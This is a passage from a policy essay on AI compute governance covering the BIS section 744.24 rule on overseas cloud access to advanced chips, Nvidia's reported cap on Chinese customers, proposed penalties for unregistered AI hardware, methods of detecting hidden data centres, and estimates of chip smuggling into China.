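The United States came close to a general KYC duty in January 2024, when BIS proposed a rule called *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. It applied to American cloud providers and had two main parts.

Providers would have needed a written programme for identifying foreign customers and the people who ultimately owned them. They would have had to record names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses, and make sure that foreign companies reselling their services did the same. These requirements had no compute threshold, so they would have covered even a foreign student renting a small web server. Providers would also have had to ask every customer for enough information to tell whether they were foreign.

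The other part would have required a provider to tell the Commerce Department when it knew that a transaction with a foreign customer could result in the training of a large AI model that might assist malicious cyber activity. The customer would not have needed permission to train, although the Commerce Secretary could have restricted or banned accounts for particular foreign people or countries. The rule would have required reports on foreign companies from any country, but not on an American company training the same model.

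In January 2025, before BIS had issued a final version, President Trump revoked the October 2023 executive order on AI. The training reports depended on that order, but the identification duty came from one Trump had signed in January 2021, so that duty kept its legal basis. The government's next major rule on rented compute instead regulated the chips in foreign data centres.

### Section 744.24

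Under the new control, section 744.24 of the EAR, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing capacity to restricted companies. A restricted company has its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. The usual licence exceptions do not apply, and BIS reviews applications case by case.

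The control still applies after delivery. If a data centre starts serving restricted companies above the threshold with chips it already has, BIS treats this as a "transfer (in-country)", and the operator needs a licence. Morrison Foerster note that this applies even if the operator had no part in the original purchase. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule has no exception for foreign data centres run by American companies. An American cloud company in Malaysia can buy chips without the destination licence that a Malaysian company needs, but it must still watch how much capacity it rents to Chinese customers.

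Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between connected buildings. BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centres", sites that share resources and workloads as a single system, even if their only connection is digital. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing capacity that serves restricted companies from the rest.

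Before selling to a foreign data centre, a supplier must also get information about the centre's KYC checks, including whether people or companies from the listed countries own or control any of the centre's customers. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. The supplier can then go ahead only if it resolves the doubt or gets a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that when a sale needs no licence, the supplier must warn the recipient that serving restricted companies above the threshold would require one.

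The phrase "for an entity" extends the control further. According to Holland & Knight, BIS applies it to a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them or supplies models to it. Read literally, the phrase could bring a Norwegian data centre under the control if a French developer rents 1,000 H100s there and sells a Chinese bank access to its model. The data centre's operator would have to know about the developer's sales, which a cloud provider seldom has reason to ask about.

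BIS tests whether a restricted company rents more than half of a data centre's capacity, and it bases that test on the same phrase in an older section of the EAR, 744.23. Because the test depends on the share of capacity rented, it could apply to a small data centre well below 12 million TPP.

The exception for commercial recommender systems covers tools that only rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. Under it, ByteDance could rent chips to choose videos for TikTok users, but not to train a chatbot, because systems that generate new content do not qualify. The operator has to report the arrangement to BIS. It would also need a way to confirm that the customer used the chips for nothing else, since the same hardware could train a language model.

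All of this has been in force since 19 November, when the Federal Register published the rule. The text made the rule effective on publication, although the Associated Press had reported on 16 November that it had taken effect immediately. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) confirms that the public comment period, which runs until 19 January 2027, does not delay compliance.

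The rule allows 30 days for shipments already on their way, and gives data centres that were providing restricted companies with significant computing power before it was published 90 days to obtain a licence. Those without one by 17 February 2027 will "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warn that it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify. An ordinary licence review can take 90 days, so an operator that waited until December to apply might not have an answer in time.

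In late November, the industry was still unsure how to comply. CNA quotes an executive at a cloud provider who complained that nobody knew how to apply for the licence. According to the same article, providers get the licence by proving they have no restricted users. The Bureau of Industry and Security says nearly the opposite in the rule's preamble, where the deadline is for data centres that do serve restricted companies and want to continue.

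### One data centre, counted in racks

Suppose a cloud company in Japan has a data centre with 40 of Nvidia's GB300 racks. Each rack holds 72 B300 chips, and the National Law Review estimates a rack's capacity at 3.888 million TPP. The data centre therefore has about 156 million TPP, nearly 13 times the threshold, but only the capacity that serves restricted companies counts towards that threshold.

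| What the company rents out | Capacity that counts | Licence needed under section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
| 40 racks to Japanese companies working only for Japanese clients | None | No |
| 3 racks to the Japanese subsidiary of a Chinese carmaker | 11.7 million TPP | No |
| 4 racks to the same subsidiary | 15.6 million TPP | Yes |
| 2 racks to the subsidiary here and 2 at a linked site in another city | 15.6 million TPP | Yes |
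| 4 racks to a Singapore company that trains a model for the carmaker | 15.6 million TPP | Yes |
| 4 racks that a Chinese retailer uses only to recommend products | None, after a report to BIS | No |

With three racks, the carmaker is just below the limit. The company could rent it six more B300 chips, but not seven.

The table applies when all the chips are already in the building. If the company rents the carmaker a fourth rack, the company itself needs a licence for the change of use. If it then orders ten more racks for Japanese hospitals, the supplier will probably need a licence for those too, because the control applies to any hardware sent to a data centre that exceeds the threshold, whoever will use it. A single Chinese contract could therefore delay the expansion of the whole site.

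Law firms differ in how they describe whether the limit applies to each restricted customer or to all of them combined. WilmerHale writes that BIS counts the access of "companies" covered by the rule, which suggests that two Chinese customers with two racks each would together exceed the limit. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to computing supplied to "a" restricted company, which could mean that each customer has its own allowance. Until BIS clarifies this, a cautious operator would count all restricted customers' computing together.

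If the site had only five racks and the carmaker rented three, the rental would be below the limit in section 744.24 but take up 60% of the site's capacity. Under BIS's reading of the older section, hardware supplied to the site would then need a licence. So a company has to check both how much computing power it provides and what share goes to any main customer.

### Whether BIS can regulate a service

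BIS used to advise companies that providing computing capacity was a service outside the EAR, because the provider did not send the user any goods, software or technology. WilmerHale calls the new rule a significant exception to that advice and says it is unclear whether BIS has the legal authority to impose all of it.

In BIS's favour, the chips are controlled goods, and export law has long restricted what foreign buyers may do with such goods. Requiring a licence to sell new chips to a data centre fits this tradition fairly well. The argument is weaker when an operator only accepts a new customer, because the chips stay in the same building with the same owner and the customer receives only the results of calculations. WilmerHale also observe that the rule does not specify which existing prohibition a licence would lift for data centres already serving restricted companies.

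BIS may be able to secure compliance without settling that question. It can refuse licences for a cloud company's next chips, and a company that cannot buy new hardware will soon lose customers. The Export Control Reform Act, on which BIS relies, also exempts the bureau's export-control decisions from most ordinary court review, so a company might have to risk an enforcement case to challenge the rule.

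BIS's claim that the older section always covered rented compute is more open to doubt. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026) summarised the rule as requiring a licence to export chips "to" restricted companies. A provider that rented most of a data centre to a Chinese company in 2024 could reasonably have relied on the earlier advice about services. Morrison Foerster call BIS's statements about such deployments significant but contestable.

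The Remote Access Security Act would remove most of the doubt about future cases by giving BIS explicit power over remote access to controlled technology. Representative Michael Lawler introduced the bill in 2025, and it has passed the House. WilmerHale reported on 18 November 2026 that it had not become law. If the Senate does not pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

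BIS had argued for the bill. Opponents of the rule can cite this as evidence that BIS knew it lacked the power, although agencies also ask for legislation to settle doubts about a power they already have. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, and WilmerHale takes this as evidence that the government was split over whether to issue it.

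### Nvidia's 49% cap

Nvidia reportedly set a limit on rented compute two weeks before the government did. It was telling data-centre companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026).

The evidence for the cap comes from five unnamed people. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026), Nvidia's staff gave the instruction verbally and the company did not confirm it. The cap reportedly applies worldwide, but only to new contracts. Stan says it limits Chinese customers' share of services, while Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, says it limits their share of revenue. Under a revenue cap, Chinese customers who get discounts for renting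 in bulk could provide 49% of the revenue and use well over half of the chips.

The cap and the federal rule can lead to opposite results. A provider with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies without breaking Nvidia's cap. Those chips total about 78 million TPP, more than six times the federal threshold, so a data centre outside the United States would need a licence. A provider with 400 H100s that rented 300 to several small Chinese companies would be far below the federal threshold but would break the cap.

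Because the cap is a percentage, it also does little to limit the total computing power available to China. A provider that doubled in size could double its Chinese business. The cap mainly reduces providers' dependence on Chinese customers, which might make it easier for them to obey a stricter rule later.

Nvidia can impose a private rule on customers around the world without legislation, and a cloud company may fear losing access to Nvidia's next chips more than it fears a fine. But a verbal rule gives customers no text to check and no right of appeal, and Nvidia can waive it for a valuable buyer without outsiders being able to tell.

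Nvidia went much further once the federal rule took effect. CNA reports that it told manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while the companies worked out how to comply. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) describes the halt as temporary. Some bankers stopped providing about $500 million in credit for Aolani's project, and CNA's sources thought ByteDance might abandon the deal. The halt also affected buyers with no Chinese customers. Stopping all sales can be the safest choice for a supplier that faces penalties for what its customers' customers do and has no settled way to check them.

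### Customers and providers outside the rule

Section 744.24 does not cover data centres in the United States. The National Law Review explains that chips installed there have not been exported, so renting them out does not trigger the rule. A Chinese company that would need a licence to rent five GB300 racks in Malaysia could rent them in Virginia without one, unless sanctions or another law prevented it. American officials could inspect the Virginia data centre and order its operator to stop the rental. But they might not know about the customer, because a 2024 proposal to make American providers identify foreign customers never became a final rule.

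In colocation, the operator of the building does not own the machines, and their owner may use a reseller to find the final customers. The operator may therefore be unable to tell a chip supplier who uses the machines, but this counts against the supplier just as a refusal would. Suppliers will have to get this information from whoever controls access to the machines. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not give companies the right to demand it.

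The extent of the building operator's liability is also uncertain. WilmerHale says the duty falls on anyone who possesses or is responsible for the hardware. That could arguably include a landlord that keeps another company's servers behind its own locked doors.

A customer can also spread its work over several providers. If a Chinese company rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers, it would have 7,000 in total, but each provider would supply only about 11 million TPP and none would exceed the threshold. The company would struggle to use them efficiently for one large training run over the internet, but could easily run experiments or serve users on each group separately. If it connected them for a single run, BIS might argue that the data centres had become linked, though no provider could see this from its own records.

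Only someone who received reports from all the providers could add up the customer's total. Providers would have to report customers well below the final limit. To catch a customer who split 2.8 million H100-hours evenly across ten providers, for example, a government would need reports on customers who used just 280,000 hours at each, the equivalent of about 390 H100s running for a month. Providers would also have to use a common identifier for each ultimate parent, or the same company could appear under ten names. A government concerned about dangerous training would need these reports on customers of every nationality.

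The rule also depends on the provider using chips that the United States controls. A Chinese cloud company could fill a data centre with chips that Huawei designed and SMIC made, and rent them to anyone. For now, limited production makes this only a partial way around the rule. CNA reports that China's leading AI developers still rely heavily on Nvidia's processors, particularly for the early stages of training. If Chinese factories produced enough competitive chips, American conditions on cloud providers would matter less to Chinese customers and would mostly burden the providers that still bought from Nvidia.

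Some developers own their compute instead of renting it. Google trains its models on its own chips in its own data centres, and a company with enough money could buy a cluster for its exclusive use. These developers have no cloud provider to check their identity, report their chip-hours or cut off their access, so the government would have to place those duties on the owner of the hardware.

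## Penalising the possession or use of unregistered hardware

Duties on owners of AI hardware would achieve little without penalties for ignoring them. No country is known to punish people simply for holding unregistered AI chips, so legislators would have to write most of the offence from scratch. A few American and Chinese rules already apply to chip users, but they were written for other purposes.

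### Possession, use and size

An offence of possession would apply to anyone who held more than a set amount of computing power without registering it. Prosecutors could prove it fairly easily, because an inspector can count chips and look them up in the register. Police could also act before any training began. However, the offence would also cover chips nobody is running, such as a reseller's stock or a university's retired servers.

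An offence of use would apply to anyone who ran chips in a forbidden way, for example by starting a large training run without approval. Such use is closer than possession to the harm that governments worry about, but it is harder to prove. A developer can delete its logs, and the run may be over by the time investigators arrive. However, only an offence of use would cover companies that rent their chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use, so a possession offence would mostly affect the companies they rent from. A law against dangerous training would probably need to require whoever holds the chips to register them and whoever trains on them to get approval.

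The threshold for the offence has to apply to the total number of chips under common control. Otherwise a company could put 16 chips in each of 20 subsidiaries and register none of them.

Proposals differ on how much computing power should require a licence. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight plans for international AI agreements in *How to Catch a GPU*. Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* would require a licence above 10¹⁷ operations a second, or about 100 H100s. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets the threshold at about 1,000 H100s. Both plans would also ban clusters above 100 times their licensing threshold. A legislature could copy this structure, with a fine for failing to register hardware above the lower threshold and a serious crime above the higher one.

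### Knowledge and responsibility

Under strict liability, prosecutors only have to show that the defendant held unregistered chips, not that the defendant knew this was an offence or even knew the chips were there. That may be reasonable for a cloud company that buys chips by the thousand and employs compliance lawyers, but it would be harsh on a laboratory that bought a used server without realising it had crossed the threshold. In American export law, a criminal conviction requires proof that the defendant acted wilfully, but the government can impose civil penalties without proving knowledge, as an appeals court held in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993).

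If prosecutors have to prove knowledge, a company may avoid finding out whether its hardware is registered. In its guidance, BIS tells exporters not to "self-blind" and warns that avoiding bad information does not protect a company from liability and usually makes its position worse. The knowledge of a single employee can also count as the company's own. A chip law could adopt the same rules and combine them with a modest fine for late registration, regardless of knowledge, and prison for deliberate concealment.

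A fine on the company is the simplest penalty, but a shell company may own nothing except the chips. The law could also penalise directors, who control the budget and can be imprisoned. It could require a named director to sign the company's register entries, much as American law requires chief executives to certify their companies' accounts. That would make it harder for the director to claim ignorance.

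Engineers often know the most about what a cluster is doing. Threatening them with prison might make some refuse to take part, but it would also give those already involved a reason to keep quiet. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would protect employees and contractors who report violations in good faith. It would cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped them from reporting, and countries would offer them and their families asylum. A national law could add immunity for the first person to report a hidden site.

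### Chips bought before the law

Millions of chips are already in use, so a new offence needs a grace period. The American rule of November 2026 on rented compute, which also puts duties on data-centre operators that already hold chips, gives existing arrangements 90 days, according to Katten. The draft treaty allows 120 days. After the deadline, a legislature can punish people for keeping unregistered chips without punishing them for having bought them.

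People who hold smuggled chips could not register them without confessing to a crime. The US Supreme Court held in 1968, in a case about firearm registration, that the right against self-incrimination could be a complete defence for someone in this position. Companies do not have this right in American law. An amnesty would solve the problem by promising that officials won't use a registration made before the deadline as evidence of smuggling. But it would also let smugglers keep their gains, and people who expected another amnesty would have less reason to obey the law now.

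Governments could also buy chips outright or let owners keep them in a monitored building, perhaps with subsidised electricity, as Scher and colleagues suggest. Officials would buy broken chips too, at a lower price, so that nobody could repair them and use them in secret. The US Constitution would require compensation for compulsory purchases. Buying 100,000 H100s at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each would cost about $3.1 billion. The programme should cover only chips bought before the government announced it, or traders could buy old chips just to sell them to the state.

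### The draft treaty's rule for clusters

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 contains the most detailed proposal for controlling chip holders. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and each member country would have to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents on its territory and bring it into a declared facility that inspectors could enter. The rule applies to possession, so a cluster above the limit kept outside such a facility would break it even if the cluster were switched off.

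Each country would also send the coalition's technical body a register of the location, type, quantity and connections of these chips, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified that it had been destroyed.

Countries would start with compulsory declarations and compare them with the sales records of chip makers, server builders and distributors. They would interview people who build and maintain data centres, and look for sites with unusual power use. Police could pose as buyers or sellers of unregistered chips. Scher and colleagues expect clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents to be under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They allow two years for clusters between 16 and 100.

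That schedule conflicts with the treaty's own deadline of 120 days for every cluster of more than 16 chips. A country that adopted the treaty would have to decide whether the owner of 24 chips became an offender on day 121 or only when officials could realistically enforce the rule.

Scher and colleagues argue for tracking down old chips even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips and not only on their share of the world total. They also doubt that voluntary declarations would be enough, because China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips. Remote checks cannot replace a physical search, since owners can refuse to install new firmware. Gathering chips in known places would also let a government switch them off quickly if a country broke the treaty.

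The treaty leaves the criminal law almost entirely to its members. Each government must ensure that clusters are in declared facilities, but the article on clusters sets no penalty for an owner who hides one. The treaty is slightly more specific about banned AI research, for which each country must have an agency that can impose penalties proportionate to the violation and severe enough to deter it, changing its laws if necessary. Members decide whether to punish violations with fines or prison, whether prosecutors must prove knowledge, and whether directors are liable. One member could therefore impose a small fine for hiding a cluster while another imposed ten years in prison, and a developer could hide its chips where the penalty was lighter.

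Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory and support controls on hardware, divide enforcement into preventing the misuse of monitored chips, keeping new chips inside the system and finding hidden chips. They expect the first two to remain workable as the threshold falls, but think that finding hidden chips will become infeasible. Scher and colleagues concede that a limit of 16 will probably be hard to enforce, but still think it may have to fall to eight.

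### Rules that already apply to users

Under section 764.2(e) of the Export Administration Regulations, BIS prohibits anyone from buying, storing, using, selling or financing an item covered by the regulations if they know that someone has broken export law in connection with it, or is about to. BIS's *Activities involving items that may have been illegally exported or reexported* states that the rule applies to foreigners as well as Americans. A Malaysian company that bought 512 H200s from a reseller and later learned that they had been exported illegally could break American law by continuing to run them.

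Congress wrote the same prohibition into the Export Control Reform Act (reproduced on CustomsMobile), so the prohibition has a firmer legal basis than BIS's disputed rule on rented compute.

Under the act, a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a criminal fine of up to $1 million. BIS can also impose a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. The act sets the fixed sum at $300,000, which inflation adjustments had raised to $374,474 in 2025. For a lease, BIS's penalty guidelines, reproduced by CustomsMobile, generally use the value of the lease. A company that leased $30 million of smuggled servers for $5 million might therefore face a penalty based on the $5 million.

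BIS can impose civil penalties on foreigners on its own. Avellar and Grunewald explain that a criminal case needs an indictment and extradition, which the Department of Justice handles. A country that does not extradite its citizens can therefore protect them from prison, although BIS can still cut a company off from American goods.

This offence is different from failing to register. It applies whether someone has one chip or 100,000, and whatever the chips are training, but not to chips that were bought lawfully and never reported to the government.

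BIS used the same prohibition against Chinese chips in May 2025. Its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) warned that Huawei's Ascend chips had probably been designed or made in violation of American export controls, so using them could break American law. The guidance targeted the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, according to Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025). Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* adds that the guidance covered people outside the United States, including those who only financed the chips.

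The BIS guidance matters mainly because of the prohibition's knowledge requirement. Freshfields reads the prohibition as covering people who had "reason to know" of a violation. Lichtenbaum (2025), in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*, describes the guidance as notice to companies everywhere that these chips were likely to be unlawful. After such a public warning, a company with many Ascend chips would find it hard to claim it did not know. But the presumption concerns the chip's origin, so the same company could train the same model on lawfully bought Nvidia chips without breaking this rule.

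China's Ministry of Commerce responded within days that anyone who carried out or helped carry out the American guidance could be breaking Chinese law. A company with offices in both countries could therefore face penalties whether it used the chips or refused to.

China has also instructed its own companies to avoid some foreign chips. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that its internet regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Reuters reported two months later that new data centres with state funding could use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would consider more advanced projects case by case. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. In January 2026 Reuters reported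 that China had approved a first batch of H200 imports, so the policy was not a complete ban.

These Chinese measures put pressure on users, as a registration offence would, but mostly through state funding and official approval. They are meant to make China less dependent on American suppliers, so a data centre could comply with them and still train any model on Huawei's chips.

### When a penalty deters

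The economist Gary Becker set out the standard model of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He assumed that people compare what they expect to gain from a crime with what they expect to lose. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, a penalty deters if:

chance of punishment × size of penalty > gain

Suppose a company could gain $10 million by hiding a cluster and had a 5% chance of being punished. To deter it, the fine would have to exceed $200 million, because 5% of $200 million is $10 million. If the company could pay only $50 million, a fine above that amount would add no deterrence, and the chance of punishment would have to exceed 20%, because 20% of $50 million is $10 million.

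Confiscating the gain as well would add little deterrence. At a 5% chance of punishment, the fine would still have to exceed $190 million, because the company would keep its gain in the other 95% of cases. For the company with $50 million, the chance of punishment needed to deter it would fall from 20% to about 17%.

By the same arithmetic, American civil penalties could be weak against a well-hidden buyer. A company that bought $30 million of smuggled chips would face a maximum civil penalty of $60 million. At a 5% chance of punishment, the expected penalty would be $3 million, so it would deter the company only if the chips added less than 10% of their price to its profit. Losing the chips, losing access to American suppliers or facing prison sentences could be stronger deterrents.

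Becker observed that collecting a fine costs the state little compared with catching offenders. This suggests that a government could save on inspectors by setting very high fines, provided offenders can pay them. Chip owners can avoid fines by putting the hardware in a shell company that cannot pay them. The law could therefore make the parent company liable or require large holders to deposit money in advance. It could also send directors to prison, although Becker counted the cost of prisons against that option.

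Much smaller penalties can deter organisations that hold little hardware. If a university department saved $2,000 of staff time by not registering its servers and had a 5% chance of being punished, a $40,000 fine would be enough to deter it. A flat penalty large enough to deter a frontier developer would ruin the department.

The model also assumes that offenders know the odds and care about money. A developer that believed it was about to build the most valuable technology in history might accept almost any fine. If an illegal training run could cause a catastrophe, punishing someone afterwards would be of little use, and a government would need to find the cluster in time to turn it off.

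### Finding a hidden site

Both deterrence and prevention therefore depend on the chance of detection, which varies greatly with the size of the site. The table gives approximate costs at the 2025 price of an H100 and shows how useful each detection method would be if the owner took no special steps to hide the site.

| | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the chips | $500,000 | $31 million | $3.1 billion |
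| Power use | 20 kilowatts | 1.3 megawatts | 130 megawatts |
| Satellite and aerial images | No use | Weak | Strong |
| Electricity records | No use | Weak | Strong, with a visit to confirm |
| Purchase and customs records | Partial | Good for open purchases | Good for open purchases |
| Whistleblowers | Few people know | Useful | Many people know |

Analysts can recognise a large data centre in satellite images mainly by its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts and fit into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. The building would need large chillers or cooling towers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings with up to 18,500 square metres of floor space have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building would stand out. But a site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100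 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

Joshua Clymer wrote a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. In its test sample, it found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. The limit of about 10,000 chips is only a rough guide, because four is a very small sample and intelligence agencies may have better methods.

A site with 100,000 H100s uses as much power as about 100,000 American homes. It would normally need its own substation and large transmission lines, which are visible from above. The owner might instead use a site that already has them, such as an aluminium smelter, so Scher and colleagues propose inspecting such sites. A government could also generate the power itself. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers could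 supply enough. They also report that each year chips do about 1.6 times as much computation per watt as the year before. At that rate, the same computing power would need only about 50 megawatts after two years.

Smaller sites are much harder to pick out. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply that between about 1,300 and 30,000 known data centres are at least as large as a 1,000-chip site, and many factories use as much power. Training BLOOM, a large language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day according to Ansari, or an average of 150 kilowatts. Millions of ordinary businesses have loads of roughly that size. If officials screened one million of them with a test that was wrong only 1% of the time, they would have about 10,000 false alarms to investigate. Electricity records would be almost useless for finding 16 H100s, which use about as much power as 16 homes.

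Sales records show who bought chips more reliably than they show where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but its survey of large data centres located only about 15%. Further work could probably identify many of the other owners, but Koopmanschap and Barten think about one million chips might remain unaccounted for, enough for ten sites with 100,000 chips each or 62,500 clusters of 16.

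Smugglers also deliberately keep chips out of customs and sales records. Scher and colleagues estimate that they had already taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest asking suppliers of other specialised data-centre parts, who may have records that reveal a site even if its chips came from the black market. For clusters of 16 to 100 chips, Scher and colleagues have more confidence in undercover police work and in paying owners to come forward.

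**People.** The chance that someone reports a hidden site rises quickly with the number of people who know about it. If each person has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, then:

chance of at least one report = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

If each person independently has a 2% chance of reporting, the chance that at least one does is 4% with two people and 98% with 200. With 12, it is about 22%, which would be just enough to deter the company in Becker's example that could pay only $50 million, if every report led to punishment. The 2% is only an illustration, and real chances are not independent, because an organisation can choose loyal staff and hide the purpose of the work from most of them. A reward would make each person more likely to report. It could also be cheaper than inspections, since the government would pay only for useful information.

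Deliberate concealment makes every method of detection less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with 100,000 chips would be hard to hide, but do not think anyone could confidently rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. Baker and colleagues write that inspectors would struggle to find an underwater data centre. These cases mostly concern governments, because a private company would have trouble building such a site without permits, lenders or contractors.

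A 16-chip site is unlikely to be detected, but its operator usually gains little by hiding it. The exception is a developer that builds hundreds of small sites and connects them, so investigators should look for links between sites.

### Privacy, harmless users and the state

Searching for small clusters would be intrusive, since officials might want customers' electricity records, lists of people who bought servers and interviews with technicians. The draft treaty also suggests monitoring where former AI researchers work. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but reply that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research, and that narrow legal powers and international oversight could limit abuse. They also argue that a company or government that built superintelligence first could gain far more power over everyone else.

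That last reply will persuade only people who think superintelligence is a realistic prospect. Raising the threshold would address more of the objection. A government that looked only for sites above 10,000 chips could rely largely on satellite images, building permits and company accounts, and would rarely need to examine small businesses. But it could not stop training runs on smaller clusters.

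A low limit would also burden harmless users. A hospital with three eight-chip servers would exceed the draft treaty's limit even if it used them only to analyse scans. The treaty allows special permission for medical training runs, but the hospital's chips would still have to be in a monitored facility. Defenders of the limit can point to compensation and remote access. A gentler national law could give small holders a warning for a first offence.

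A broad offence also lets officials choose whom to prosecute. If thousands of small organisations forgot to update the register, a government could pursue a critic and ignore a friendly company that did the same. Requiring proof of deliberate concealment would protect people who made honest mistakes. Fixed civil fines and published decisions would make unequal treatment easier to see, although neither would force a prosecutor to prosecute a company the government considered important to national security.

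Domestic penalties cannot control a government that is hiding the chips itself, because it also runs the police and the courts. The draft treaty tries to address this with foreign inspections. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a decision by the treaty's Executive Council, up to 20 times a year. But the council would initially consist of the United States and China, and it could order an inspection only by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory.

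Scher and colleagues expect both countries to also rely on their own intelligence agencies and on defectors attracted by the offer of asylum. If a country refused to stop its programme, the others could impose sanctions and eventually take stronger action to disrupt it. Becker's calculation still applies, but the penalty would be whatever other countries were willing to impose on a major power. That power's government might expect a military advantage worth more than the lost trade.

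## What export controls have stopped and what got through

The American export controls of October 2022 are the longest test so far of whether a government can keep AI chips from determined buyers. Because they target China, they are mostly evidence of how well duties on suppliers work against foreign customers who have money and can buy through intermediaries.

### How many chips smugglers moved

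Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so analysts estimate the number from court cases, press investigations and online advertisements. Large-scale smuggling seems to have begun after October 2023, when BIS stopped Nvidia from selling its A800 and H800 chips to China. In *Written Testimony* to the House science committee, Allen said he knew of no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before then, but industry sources had told him that large operations were moving H100s by early 2024.

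The table gives central estimates in H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Year | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 140,000 | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Total to end of 2025 | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, modelled two routes for smuggling AI chips into China in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). On one route, shell companies buy small batches from resellers in third countries and send them on. On the other, a working cloud company buys large volumes directly from server builders and re-exports part of them. CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. Epoch AI converts that to 103,000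 H100-equivalents, assuming that about a third were older, slower A100s.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, takes its 2024 figure from CNAS and uses a simulation to estimate 2025. The central estimate for 2025 was 240,000 until American prosecutors announced the Super Micro indictment, which raised it by 30% to 312,000.

*Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) uses two methods to estimate how many AI chips were smuggled into China. On the export side, Epoch's analysts totalled the diversions alleged in 2024 and 2025, reduced the total to allow for false claims and chips that never arrived, and then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. On the Chinese side, they multiplied the likely number of dealers by what each might sell in a year. The first method gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about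 700,000. The combined estimate is about 660,000, which is closer to the higher figure than one might expect because averaging two skewed distributions raises the median.

The biggest unknown is the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch AI's central guess is a quarter, with a range from 10% to 80%. The same known cases imply eight times as much smuggling if the share is 10% than if it is 80%. Epoch AI's count of dealers also follows CNAS's method, and ChinaTalk uses CNAS's figure for 2024, so the agreement among the three estimates is weaker support than three separate measurements would be.

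Trade statistics provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference was all AI servers at the prices in the Super Micro case, it would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents. But some of the gap may exist because countries classify and value the same goods differently.

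Documents that name particular chips record much smaller quantities. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, often as part of much larger contracts. These records are good evidence that smuggling continued, but they reveal little about its scale.

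### Lawful purchases, Chinese chips and rented compute

Smuggling was one of four ways for Chinese companies to get computing power. ChinaTalk estimates the others as follows, again in H100-equivalents.

| Source | Central estimate | 90% range |
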